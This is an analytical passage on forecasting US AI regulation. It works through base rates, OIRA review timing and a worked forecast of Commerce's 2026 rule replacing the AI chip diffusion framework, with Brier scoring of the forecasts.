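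The choice of cases affects the share issued as much as chance does. Commerce has issued at least four interim final rules on advanced chips and AI exports since October 2022, and adding them would raise the share from four of eight (50 percent) to eight of twelve (67 percent). The FCC proposed a rule on AI-generated calls in August 2024. Adding only that rule to the original eight, as unfinished, would lower the share to four of nine (44 percent).

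The table includes only rules that reached at least a public notice. It omits rules that an agency listed but dropped before publishing anything, and including those would lower the rate. It also omits small rules that mention AI in passing, which few people would think to include. Most of these probably arrive without trouble, so adding them would raise the rate.

The change of president further limits the comparison. Four of the eight rules were unfinished on 20 January 2025, and none has become final since. The new administration opposed much of what Biden's agencies had planned for AI, so we can learn little from these cases about how often an agency finishes an AI rule that its president wants. Copeland's cohorts, by contrast, had the same president throughout.

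These proposals also show the rush before the handover. In late September 2024, agencies had five of them pending, including the connected car rule that Commerce proposed that week. They finished two of the five (40 percent) by the inauguration, close to the earlier estimate of 37 percent for a major final-stage rule in a president's last four months. Five cases are too few to test that estimate.

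### What the issued rules had in common

Among these eight rules, those with a national security purpose were issued no more often than the others. Two of the four issued rules had a security purpose (the investment limits and the connected car ban). So did two of the four that failed to arrive, the cloud identity checks and the reports from AI developers, both of which Commerce justified on security grounds.

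The two security rules that were finalized each took about four months from proposal to final text, compared with nine and 14 months for the other two rules. Both security rules began with an advance notice, which is a sign of a slow rulemaking among economically significant rules in general. Agencies have more freedom to move quickly when a rule concerns foreign affairs or an emergency that the president has declared.

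The target of the rule may matter more than its legal basis. The investment and car rules mainly targeted China, and both parties in Congress supported such limits. Congress wrote its own version of the investment limits into the annual defense law in December 2025. The developer reporting rule would have put a new duty on American AI companies, and the cloud rule would have required American cloud providers to check their foreign customers. This explanation fits the cases, but with only four on each side, it is easy to find an explanation that fits.

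Congress directly required only the home valuation rule, in the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010. The rule arrived about 14 years later, which is consistent with the earlier finding that a statute does more to keep agencies from abandoning a rule than to make them finish it on time.

ONC already ran a certification program that hospitals relied on, so it could add requirements for algorithms to existing criteria. The SEC proposal, by contrast, would have created a broad new set of duties for brokers and investment advisers. The industry fought it, and the SEC withdrew it along with 13 other proposals.

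For a forecaster looking at these cases in mid-2024, the most useful question would have been which rules the agency could finish before January. It would have been almost as useful to ask which rules the other party also wanted.

### How unfinished rules fade

On 11 September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed reporting requirements for developers of advanced AI models in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The proposal carried out part of President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

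The entry was still at the final rule stage in the Spring 2025 agenda, which came out more than seven months after the revocation, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). Taken literally, that listing meant final action was due within a year. A forecaster who applied the 41 percent base rate would have been far too optimistic, because the order behind the rule no longer existed.

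By 2026, this rule and the cloud identity rule were both missing from the list of top priorities in the Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities*. That list has only three BIS rules, so their absence is weak evidence by itself, but it supports the same conclusion as the revoked order.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) never proposed a rule on commercial surveillance, meaning the collection and analysis of people's data for profit. It published an advance notice in August 2022 and extended the comment period to 21 November, as ExecutiveGov's *FTC Stretches Deadline for Public Comment on Commercial Surveillance ANPR* reported. The FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists 11 current rulemakings likely to affect small businesses, and commercial surveillance is not among them. Its absence doesn't amount to a withdrawal, because the agenda lists only some of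 the agency's rulemakings.

Better evidence came from outside the agenda. Data Privacy + Security Insider reported that Chris Mufarrige, head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told a privacy conference on 27 January 2026 that there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in the agency's rulemaking pipeline. A month earlier, the FTC had set aside its 2024 settlement with Rytr, a company whose AI writing assistant could produce fake product reviews. A plain statement from the official in charge should count for much more in a forecast than a missing agenda entry.

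### AI entries in the 2026 agenda

AI is a small part of the latest agenda. OIRA's *Introduction to the 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026) promotes deregulation, energy and immigration enforcement and doesn't mention AI. The main AI entries come from Commerce and the health department. The Commerce entries below are taken from *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

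| Planned rule | Next step in the 2026 agenda | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of the AI disclosure duty in medical software (HTI-5) | Final rule, August 2026 | Published 28 October 2026 |
| New framework for AI chip exports | Interim final rule, within 12 months | Not under White House review on 8 September 2026 |
| Final version of the October 2022 chip controls | Final rule, within 12 months | Not under White House review on 8 September 2026 |
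| Final version of the December 2024 chip controls | Final rule, within 12 months | Not under White House review on 8 September 2026 |
| Extra checks in the supply chain for advanced chips | Final rule, long-term | No action expected before July 2027 |
| Security risks in data center transactions | Interim final rule, long-term | No action expected before July 2027 |
| Foreign technology in large connected vehicles | Proposal, long-term | No action expected before July 2027 |

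The export framework is the replacement for a Biden-era rule. Commerce withdrew an earlier draft from White House review in March 2026, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported.

The other five Commerce entries had all been at the final rule stage in the Spring 2025 edition. Ten months later, none had produced its final rule. Commerce had moved three of them to the long-term section, and the rule on large vehicles had gone backwards, from a final rule to a proposal. The constant-chance formula gives each final-stage rule a 36 percent chance of arriving within ten months:

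> chance that none of five arrives = (1 − 0.36)^5 ≈ 11 percent

Five failures are therefore somewhat worse than the base rate predicts, but bad luck could explain them. One bureau was also responsible for all five, and a single decision about trade with China could delay several at once, so a run of failures is more likely than the formula suggests.

The supply chain rule had an October 2025 date in the earlier edition. If Commerce takes no action before July 2027, it will be at least 20 months late. A rule on technologies that partner countries also control, including some chipmaking equipment, had a July 2025 date and is now also listed as long-term. That date had already passed when the Spring 2025 edition came out in September 2025.

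The two entries for "final versions" of chip controls cover controls that have applied since October 2022 and December 2024, so they resemble the 12 confirmations of interim rules in Copeland's cohort rather than forecasts of new restrictions. The October 2022 controls had gone almost four years without a final version when the 2026 edition came out.

One AI-related chip rule did arrive between the two editions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg list it as a completed final rule that eased licensing for exports of certain semiconductors to China and Macau. None of the titles that Export Compliance Daily highlighted from the earlier edition clearly describes it, but several were as vague as "Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations", and one of those could have covered the chip rule. A vague entry may satisfy the 2025 order against issuing unlisted rules, but it is almost useless for forecasting.

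According to Sidley, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has listed rules to adapt its standards to vehicles without manual controls, along with a more ambitious plan for measuring how well automated driving systems perform. Overdrive's *FMCSA, other agencies update timelines for bevy of in-progress regs* reports that the agency that regulates trucking plans to propose a rule on trucks with such systems. On 8 September 2026, OIRA was not reviewing any rules from the highway safety agency, so a significant proposal from it was not about to appear.

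### A repeal that arrived two months late

HTI-5 is the best recent test because it has a projected date, a review date and an outcome. ONC proposed it on 29 December 2025. The 2026 agenda projected the final rule for August, according to Fenwick's *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda*. ONC published the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 28 October, 58 days after the end of the projected month.

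The review date would have warned a forecaster. OIRA received the draft on 28 July, which left 34 days until the end of August. With an average review of 75 days, the earlier formula gives:

> chance of clearance by 31 August = 0.95 × (1 − e^(−34/75)) ≈ 35 percent
>
> chance of clearance by 26 October = 0.95 × (1 − e^(−90/75)) ≈ 66 percent

ONC announced the final rule on 26 October. OIRA had promised to review deregulatory actions within 28 days, but this review lasted at least 42, since the draft was still pending on 8 September. ONC took about ten months to get from the proposal to the final text of the repeal, HTI-5, compared with nine for HTI-1, the rule it undid.

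In its proposed HTI-5 rule, ONC planned to remove 34 of the 60 criteria in its health IT certification program and revise seven. The final rule removed 14 and revised seven, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. ONC also put off its decisions on "information blocking", or obstructing access to health data. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes the final rule as significantly scaled back.

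*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the final rule kept the AI provision intact, removing the disclosure requirements that the industry calls "model cards". A forecast that ONC would repeal these requirements was right, but a forecast that it would remove most of the 34 criteria was wrong. The estimated savings were about $1.5 billion both before and after the changes, so the figure did not reflect how much of the proposal ONC had dropped.

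Most of HTI-5 takes effect 60 days after publication, on 27 December 2026, and the rest on 1 January 2027. The AI disclosure duty will have lasted about two years. So at least one of the four issued rules in the first table has already lost its main AI provision.

### Deadlines in executive orders

Presidents also make promises about AI in executive orders and action plans, often with deadlines that never appear in the agenda. In *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho of Stanford University (2022) made the first systematic check of whether agencies keep these promises. They examined 45 requirements in the AI in Government Act of 2020 and two executive orders from Trump's first term. The orders covered AI research and standards and the government's own use of AI (see also Public Citizen, 2026).

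The Stanford researchers found public evidence of completion for fewer than 40 percent of the requirements placed on agencies. The true share may be higher, because an agency may finish a task without telling anyone, but the verified share is the one that matters for a forecasting question that requires public proof. Nearly half of the agencies the researchers checked had not published the required inventory of their AI uses, including some that demonstrably used machine learning.

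The record for Biden's 2023 order looks much better. In July 2024 the White House announced that agencies had completed on schedule every task due by then. That was the administration's own account, and many of the tasks were reports, guidance or first steps that did not require a full rulemaking.

The cloud identity rule illustrates the difference between proposing a rule and finishing it. Biden's 2023 order gave Commerce 90 days to propose requirements for cloud providers whose foreign customers train large AI models. The deadline fell on Sunday 28 January 2024, and Commerce published the proposal the next day. The same proposal included basic identity checks that a January 2021 order had told Commerce to propose within 180 days, so it was two and a half years late under that order. Neither order produced a final rule. A forecaster who counted the 2023 order's deadline as met would have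 been right about the proposal but learned little about whether cloud companies would ever have to comply.

Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws set three tasks due on 11 March 2026. The FTC was to explain how consumer protection law applies to AI. Commerce was to identify "onerous" state laws and to set conditions linking broadband money to those laws. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that none of the three was complete or public by 24 April, six weeks after the deadline. An FTC spokesman said its statement would come out "very soon". By then the White House had released a four-page outline for a federal law, which the order also called for.

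The three missed deadlines are weaker evidence against the agencies than they seem. If agencies met deadlines in executive orders as often as statutory ones, about 47 percent of the time, the chance of missing all three would be 0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53, or about 15 percent. Commerce was also responsible for two of the three tasks, so one delay there could have caused both misses. The misses are a reason to doubt the dates in such orders, especially when the task is legally new, but they don't show that agencies will ignore the tasks.

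### The FCC's national reporting standard

The same order requires the FCC to consider whether to create a national standard for AI reporting and transparency that would override conflicting state laws, but it does not commit the FCC to issuing a rule. The FCC has to start only after the Commerce Department has identified those laws, and Axios puts the interval at 90 days.

If Commerce had published its list on time, the FCC's date would have been 9 June 2026. Even a list published on 24 April would have moved it to 23 July. Each day Commerce delays adds a day to the FCC's schedule, so a forecaster should check whether Commerce has published its list before giving any weight to the FCC date.

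Considering a standard is also several steps short of adopting one. The FCC could open an inquiry, collect comments and decide that it lacks the legal authority. If it did publish a proposal in late July 2026 and then moved at the median pace of about a year, a final standard would arrive around July 2027. Courts might still block it. The chance of a binding standard is the product of the chances at each step:

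> chance of a standard in force = chance the FCC proposes one × chance it finishes the rule × chance the rule survives in court

Assuming an even chance at each step, the combined probability is about 12 percent. That assumption is probably too high for the first step. The agenda is a poor guide to FCC rules, so a notice on the commission's meeting schedule or a draft at OIRA would be a better sign.

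Action plans are even harder to score. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends more than 90 federal actions, generally without deadlines, so most of them can't be counted as late. A recommendation becomes easier to forecast once an agency turns it into a rulemaking with a RIN, as Commerce did with the plan's export controls. Until then, the wording is the best guide. An instruction to "issue" a rule deserves more weight than one to "propose" it, and one to "consider" it deserves much less.

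### The European Commission's work programme

The European Commission publishes a work programme each year that lists the laws it intends to propose. Unlike a US agency, the Commission usually can't finish a major law alone, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the text. In September 2022 it proposed an AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to claim compensation. The Commission foresaw no agreement on the proposal, so it listed it for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme, published that February, and formally withdrew it later that year. The proposal had lasted about three years, compared with almost two for the SEC's. The work programme helps forecasters because it lists the proposals the Commission plans to withdraw, with a reason for each. An American agency can leave an abandoned rule on the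 agenda for years, as Commerce did for a time with its reporting rule for AI developers.

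## A worked forecast of one AI rule, from listing to outcome

In September 2025 the Commerce Department listed a rule to rescind the Biden administration's worldwide controls on exports of AI chips. The rule came out 76 days after the agenda's 12-month window closed, under a different title and RIN. A forecaster using the base rates from the earlier sections would have done reasonably well over the year, except for two weeks in the middle. The wording of the question would have strongly affected whether the forecast counted as right.

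### Five titles and two RINs

On 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), or BIS, published an interim final rule called "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". It set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and for the weights of the most advanced AI models. Weights are the numbers inside a model that determine how it turns an input into an output. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule.

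On 7 May, BIS sent a rescission of the rule to the White House for review, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Diffusion Rule Recision to OMB* (2025). A few days later, Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. But no rescission appeared in the Federal Register, so the rule formally remained in place.

The Spring 2025 agenda, published on 4 September, had two entries on the subject. One listed the rescission at the final rule stage under the original RIN, 0694-AJ90. The other listed a replacement at the proposed rule stage, with a target of August 2025. Baker Botts' *Spring 2025 Unified Agenda Outlines New AI Export Control Framework* pointed out that this target had already passed.

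BIS sent OIRA a new draft on 26 February 2026 (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026) and withdrew it 15 days later. In the 2026 agenda, the Department of Commerce combined the rescission and the replacement in one planned interim final rule. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) read the plan as aiming for 30 September, the end of the fiscal year, but the rule came out on 19 November.

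| Date | Title | RIN |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion | 0694-AJ90 |
| September 2025 | Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion | 0694-AJ90 |
| February 2026 | AI Action Plan Implementation | 0694-AJ90 |
| July 2026 | Implementation of the AI Action Plan Through Export Controls | 0694-AJ90 |
| November 2026 | Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors | 0694-AK50 |

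### Writing a question that can be settled

"Will Commerce repeal the AI chip rule within a year?" sounds clear, but people could argue about almost every word of it. A better version for September 2025 would be:

> Will BIS publish a final or interim final rule in the Federal Register between 5 September 2025 and 4 September 2026 that removes the control on AI model weights (ECCN 4E091) created by the rule at 90 FR 4544, RIN 0694-AJ90? A rule with a different RIN counts. Press releases, guidance, proposed rules and drafts under White House review do not count.

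ECCN 4E091 is the code for model weights on the government's list of controlled exports. The question uses this code because "rescind" is too vague. In the agenda entry, BIS said it intended to rescind only "portions" of the January 2025 rule, so careful readers could disagree about whether a partial repeal was enough. Anyone can check whether a code is still on the list. The drawback is that if BIS had repealed the chip controls but kept the one on model weights, the answer would have been "no" even though most people would say the rule was gone.

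The forecast question needs to exclude the press release explicitly. In one version, Commerce said it had "announced" a rescission, and in the other that it had "initiated" one. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the non-enforcement policy in the press release was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. Commerce had argued that it was only a first step. GAO agreed that the planned rescission was not yet a final action, but found that the order to stop enforcing was. If the question asked only whether Commerce would "issue a rule" ending the export controls, someone could reasonably argue that it already had.

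Two other documents could have complicated the forecast, but neither removed the model weights control. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a final rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published on 15 January 2026, changed how the bureau reviews license applications for exports of certain semiconductors. By early June, BIS had also issued guidance on which of the older license requirements still applied to companies headquartered in China (Holland & Knight, 2026).

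Allowing a different RIN was already reasonable in September 2025, because the agenda had two entries and BIS could have used either one to repeal the old rule. The results below show how much the wording mattered.

| Question about BIS | By 4 September 2026 | By 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Will it publish a final rule on AI chip exports? | Yes | Yes |
| Will it remove the model weights control in a final or interim final rule? | No | Yes |
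| Will it publish the rescission under RIN 0694-AJ90? | No | No |
| Will it rescind the whole January 2025 rule? | No | No, it kept some provisions |

### September 2025: adjusting the base rate

The forecast starts from the 41 percent chance that a major final-stage rule arrives within 12 months. That rate comes from economically significant and major rules, but BIS had marked this entry "Other Significant". There is no measured rate for that class, so the forecast uses 41 percent as a substitute.

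The adjustments below are all judgement, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

| Consideration | Change in percentage points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | −5 | BIS had about 40 other entries at the final rule stage |
| Legal deadline | 0 | No known deadline from Congress or a court |
| Notice and comment | +5 | BIS can issue export controls without a proposal |
| Political priority | +15 | The administration had publicly promised to end the rule |
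| Non-enforcement | −10 | Companies already had the relief they wanted |

The exemption from notice and comment deserves limited weight in this forecast. Most final-stage rules have already been through a proposal and a comment period, so the exemption mainly puts this rule in the same position as the others. It would matter much more for an entry at the proposed rule stage.

Non-enforcement made the formal repeal less urgent, despite its political priority. Commerce had called the old policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive", which suggests it wanted to be rid of them. But once BIS had stopped enforcing the rule, companies had little reason to press for its repeal. Agencies were probably slow to confirm the interim rules in Copeland's cohort for a similar reason.

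The adjustments bring the forecast to 46 percent, or about 45, since guesses like these don't justify more precision. The forecast has moved only four points, which is common when some reasons raise the estimate and others lower it. Counting both kinds is better than counting only the reasons that favor a quick repeal.

The first White House submission was another warning. A forecaster using the OIRA formula on 7 May 2025 would have given the rescission a 76 percent chance of clearing review by 4 September:

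> 0.95 × (1 − e^(−120/75)) ≈ 76 percent

No rule had appeared by then. Evidently the administration had a draft but had not settled on a policy.

### February 2026: the draft reaches the White House

By late February only 190 days of the window were left, and the constant-chance formula gave 24 percent for that period.

The submission on 26 February changed the forecast completely:

> chance of clearance by 4 September = 0.95 × (1 − e^(−190/75)) ≈ 87 percent

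The inputs are measured or estimated from public counts, but lowering the result to 80 percent is a judgement. BIS would still have to publish the rule after clearance, and the previous draft it sent to the same office did not lead to a rule.

### March 2026: the withdrawal

The White House budget office's website changed on 13 March to show that the review was over and Commerce had withdrawn the rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The draft would have required US approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world. Outside the first month of a new presidency, only about one review in twenty ends in withdrawal.

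News reports were mixed on what would happen next. Freifeld, reporting for Reuters, quoted a US official saying the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft". The quote is nearly worthless as evidence, because every rule under review is a draft. Chemical Facility Security News expected BIS to resubmit "sooner rather than later", since AI was high on the administration's agenda. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* later attributed the withdrawal to objections from the US AI industry. If the industry objected to the basic idea of worldwide permits, BIS would need a new policy before it could write a new draft, which would take longer than fixing details.

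A forecaster can split the problem into two steps. Suppose there was a 35 percent chance that BIS would send a new draft by early June. It would then have three months to clear review, for which the OIRA formula gives 66 percent:

> 0.35 × 0.66 ≈ 23 percent

The 35 percent is a guess. The resulting forecast is close to the 22 percent that the constant-chance formula gives any final-stage rule with 175 days left, so the withdrawal returned it roughly to where it would have been if BIS had never submitted the draft. Zero would have been too low, because Commerce still had a RIN, a published plan and an unenforced rule to deal with.

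### July to November 2026: the window closes and the rule arrives

When the 2026 agenda came out on 3 July, the formula gave a 9 percent chance for the remaining 63 days. Commerce's target was the end of September, almost four weeks after the question closed, and agencies rarely finish early, so a lower forecast of 5 percent was sensible.

In late August, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reported that officials were working on a different kind of rule. Chinese companies could not freely buy the most advanced American chips, but they could rent them over the internet from data centers in other countries. Tom's Hardware, summarizing the report, wrote that Commerce might show the rule to trade groups as early as September. This news lowered the forecast to about 1 percent with a week left, and on 4 September the answer was "no".

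For anyone with a later deadline, the same report was good news, because it was the first sign since March that someone was drafting the rule. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* followed in November. BIS announced the rule on 15 November, filed it for public inspection the next day, and published it on 19 November as 91 FR 74970 (Gayed 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*). The answer to a forecast question with a 17 November deadline would have depended on which of those three dates counted.

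The rule removes most of the January 2025 framework, including the model weights control, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It keeps a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of an older control on foreign-made chips. It requires licenses for chips going to data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licenses too, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States.

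Little of this could have been predicted from the agenda. In July, Commerce had described a "streamlined framework" for spreading American technology abroad and had not mentioned remote access. Since 2009, BIS had held that cloud computing services were outside its export rules, the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule substantially narrows that position.

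The agency named in the entry may not have written the final text. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving the former chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Work on remote access was already under way in August, so the scandal may have affected the timing more than the idea. BIS's past speed was a weak guide to a rule that other parts of the government were directing.

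### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is a standard measure of how good a probability forecast was:

> Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Someone who takes "final rule stage" literally might always say 95 percent. If 41 percent of such rules actually arrive within the year, the average scores over many rules would be:

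> always saying 95 percent: 0.41 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.59 × 0.95² ≈ 0.53
>
> always saying 41 percent: 0.41 × (1 − 0.41)² + 0.59 × 0.41² ≈ 0.24

Knowing the base rate cuts the penalty by more than half. The table below scores the forecasts for the export rule against an outcome of 0. The third column comes from the published rates and formulas based on them, and the fourth includes judgement.

| Date | New information | Calculated | With judgement | Brier score, with judgement |
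|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 September 2025 | Listed at the final rule stage | 41% | 45% | 0.20 |
| 26 February 2026 | Draft reaches OIRA | 87% | 80% | 0.64 |
| 13 March 2026 | Draft withdrawn | 22% | 23% | 0.05 |
| 3 July 2026 | New agenda, end-of-September target | 9% | 5% | 0.00 |
| 28 August 2026 | Report of a different draft | 1% | 1% | 0.00 |

Weighting each of the five scores by the number of days its forecast stood gives an average of 0.14. A plain average would give the forecast that stood for 15 days as much weight as the one that stood for almost six months. Someone who said 41 percent in September and never updated would have scored 0.17, and someone who stayed at 95 percent would have scored 0.90. Most of the improvement over 0.90 came from starting at a reasonable number, and the updates added a little more. The score would have been better if the September forecast had fallen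 month by month instead of staying at 45 percent until February.

The 80 percent forecast drew the heaviest penalty. It was in place for 4 percent of the year but accounts for 19 percent of the total penalty. It was still a reasonable forecast, since events given an 80 percent chance should fail to happen one time in five. A forecaster who responded to this case by ignoring OIRA submissions would do worse on most other rules.

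A score from one rule can't show that the method works, and whoever reconstructed these forecasts already knew the outcome. A fair test would need dozens of forecasts recorded in advance.

Changing the deadline can also reverse the result. With 16 months instead of 12, the question would run until 4 January 2027 and the answer would be "yes". On the same five dates, the formulas would have given 51, 94, 35, 24 and 17 percent. The February forecast, the worst in the table, would become the best, and the last would score 0.69. After February, the calculated chance kept falling even as the rule got closer, because the formula doesn't use news reports. A forecaster with the longer deadline should have raised the estimate well above 17 percent after the August report, and raised it again in November.

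### Common mistakes

One mistake is to read a projected date as a commitment. The replacement's August 2025 date had passed before the public saw it, and the rule missed the end of fiscal 2026 by 50 days. A forecaster who adopted each new date would have been wrong both times.

Another mistake is to treat a missing entry as proof that no rule is coming. The number 0694-AK50 probably did not exist in September 2025, because the system assigns RINs in sequence and 0694-AK43 belongs to the chip rule of January 2026. Someone following only the old number, in the agenda or on OIRA's list, could have missed the new rule until BIS announced it. Searching by subject takes longer but is less likely to miss a rule.

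People also mistake a proposal for a binding rule. In September 2025, BIS planned only a proposal for the replacement framework. Even if it had arrived on time, companies would have had a draft to comment on and no new duties. About 49 percent of major proposals appear within 12 months, and the final text typically takes about another year, so anyone using that entry to forecast binding controls by September 2026 should have put the probability far below 49 percent.
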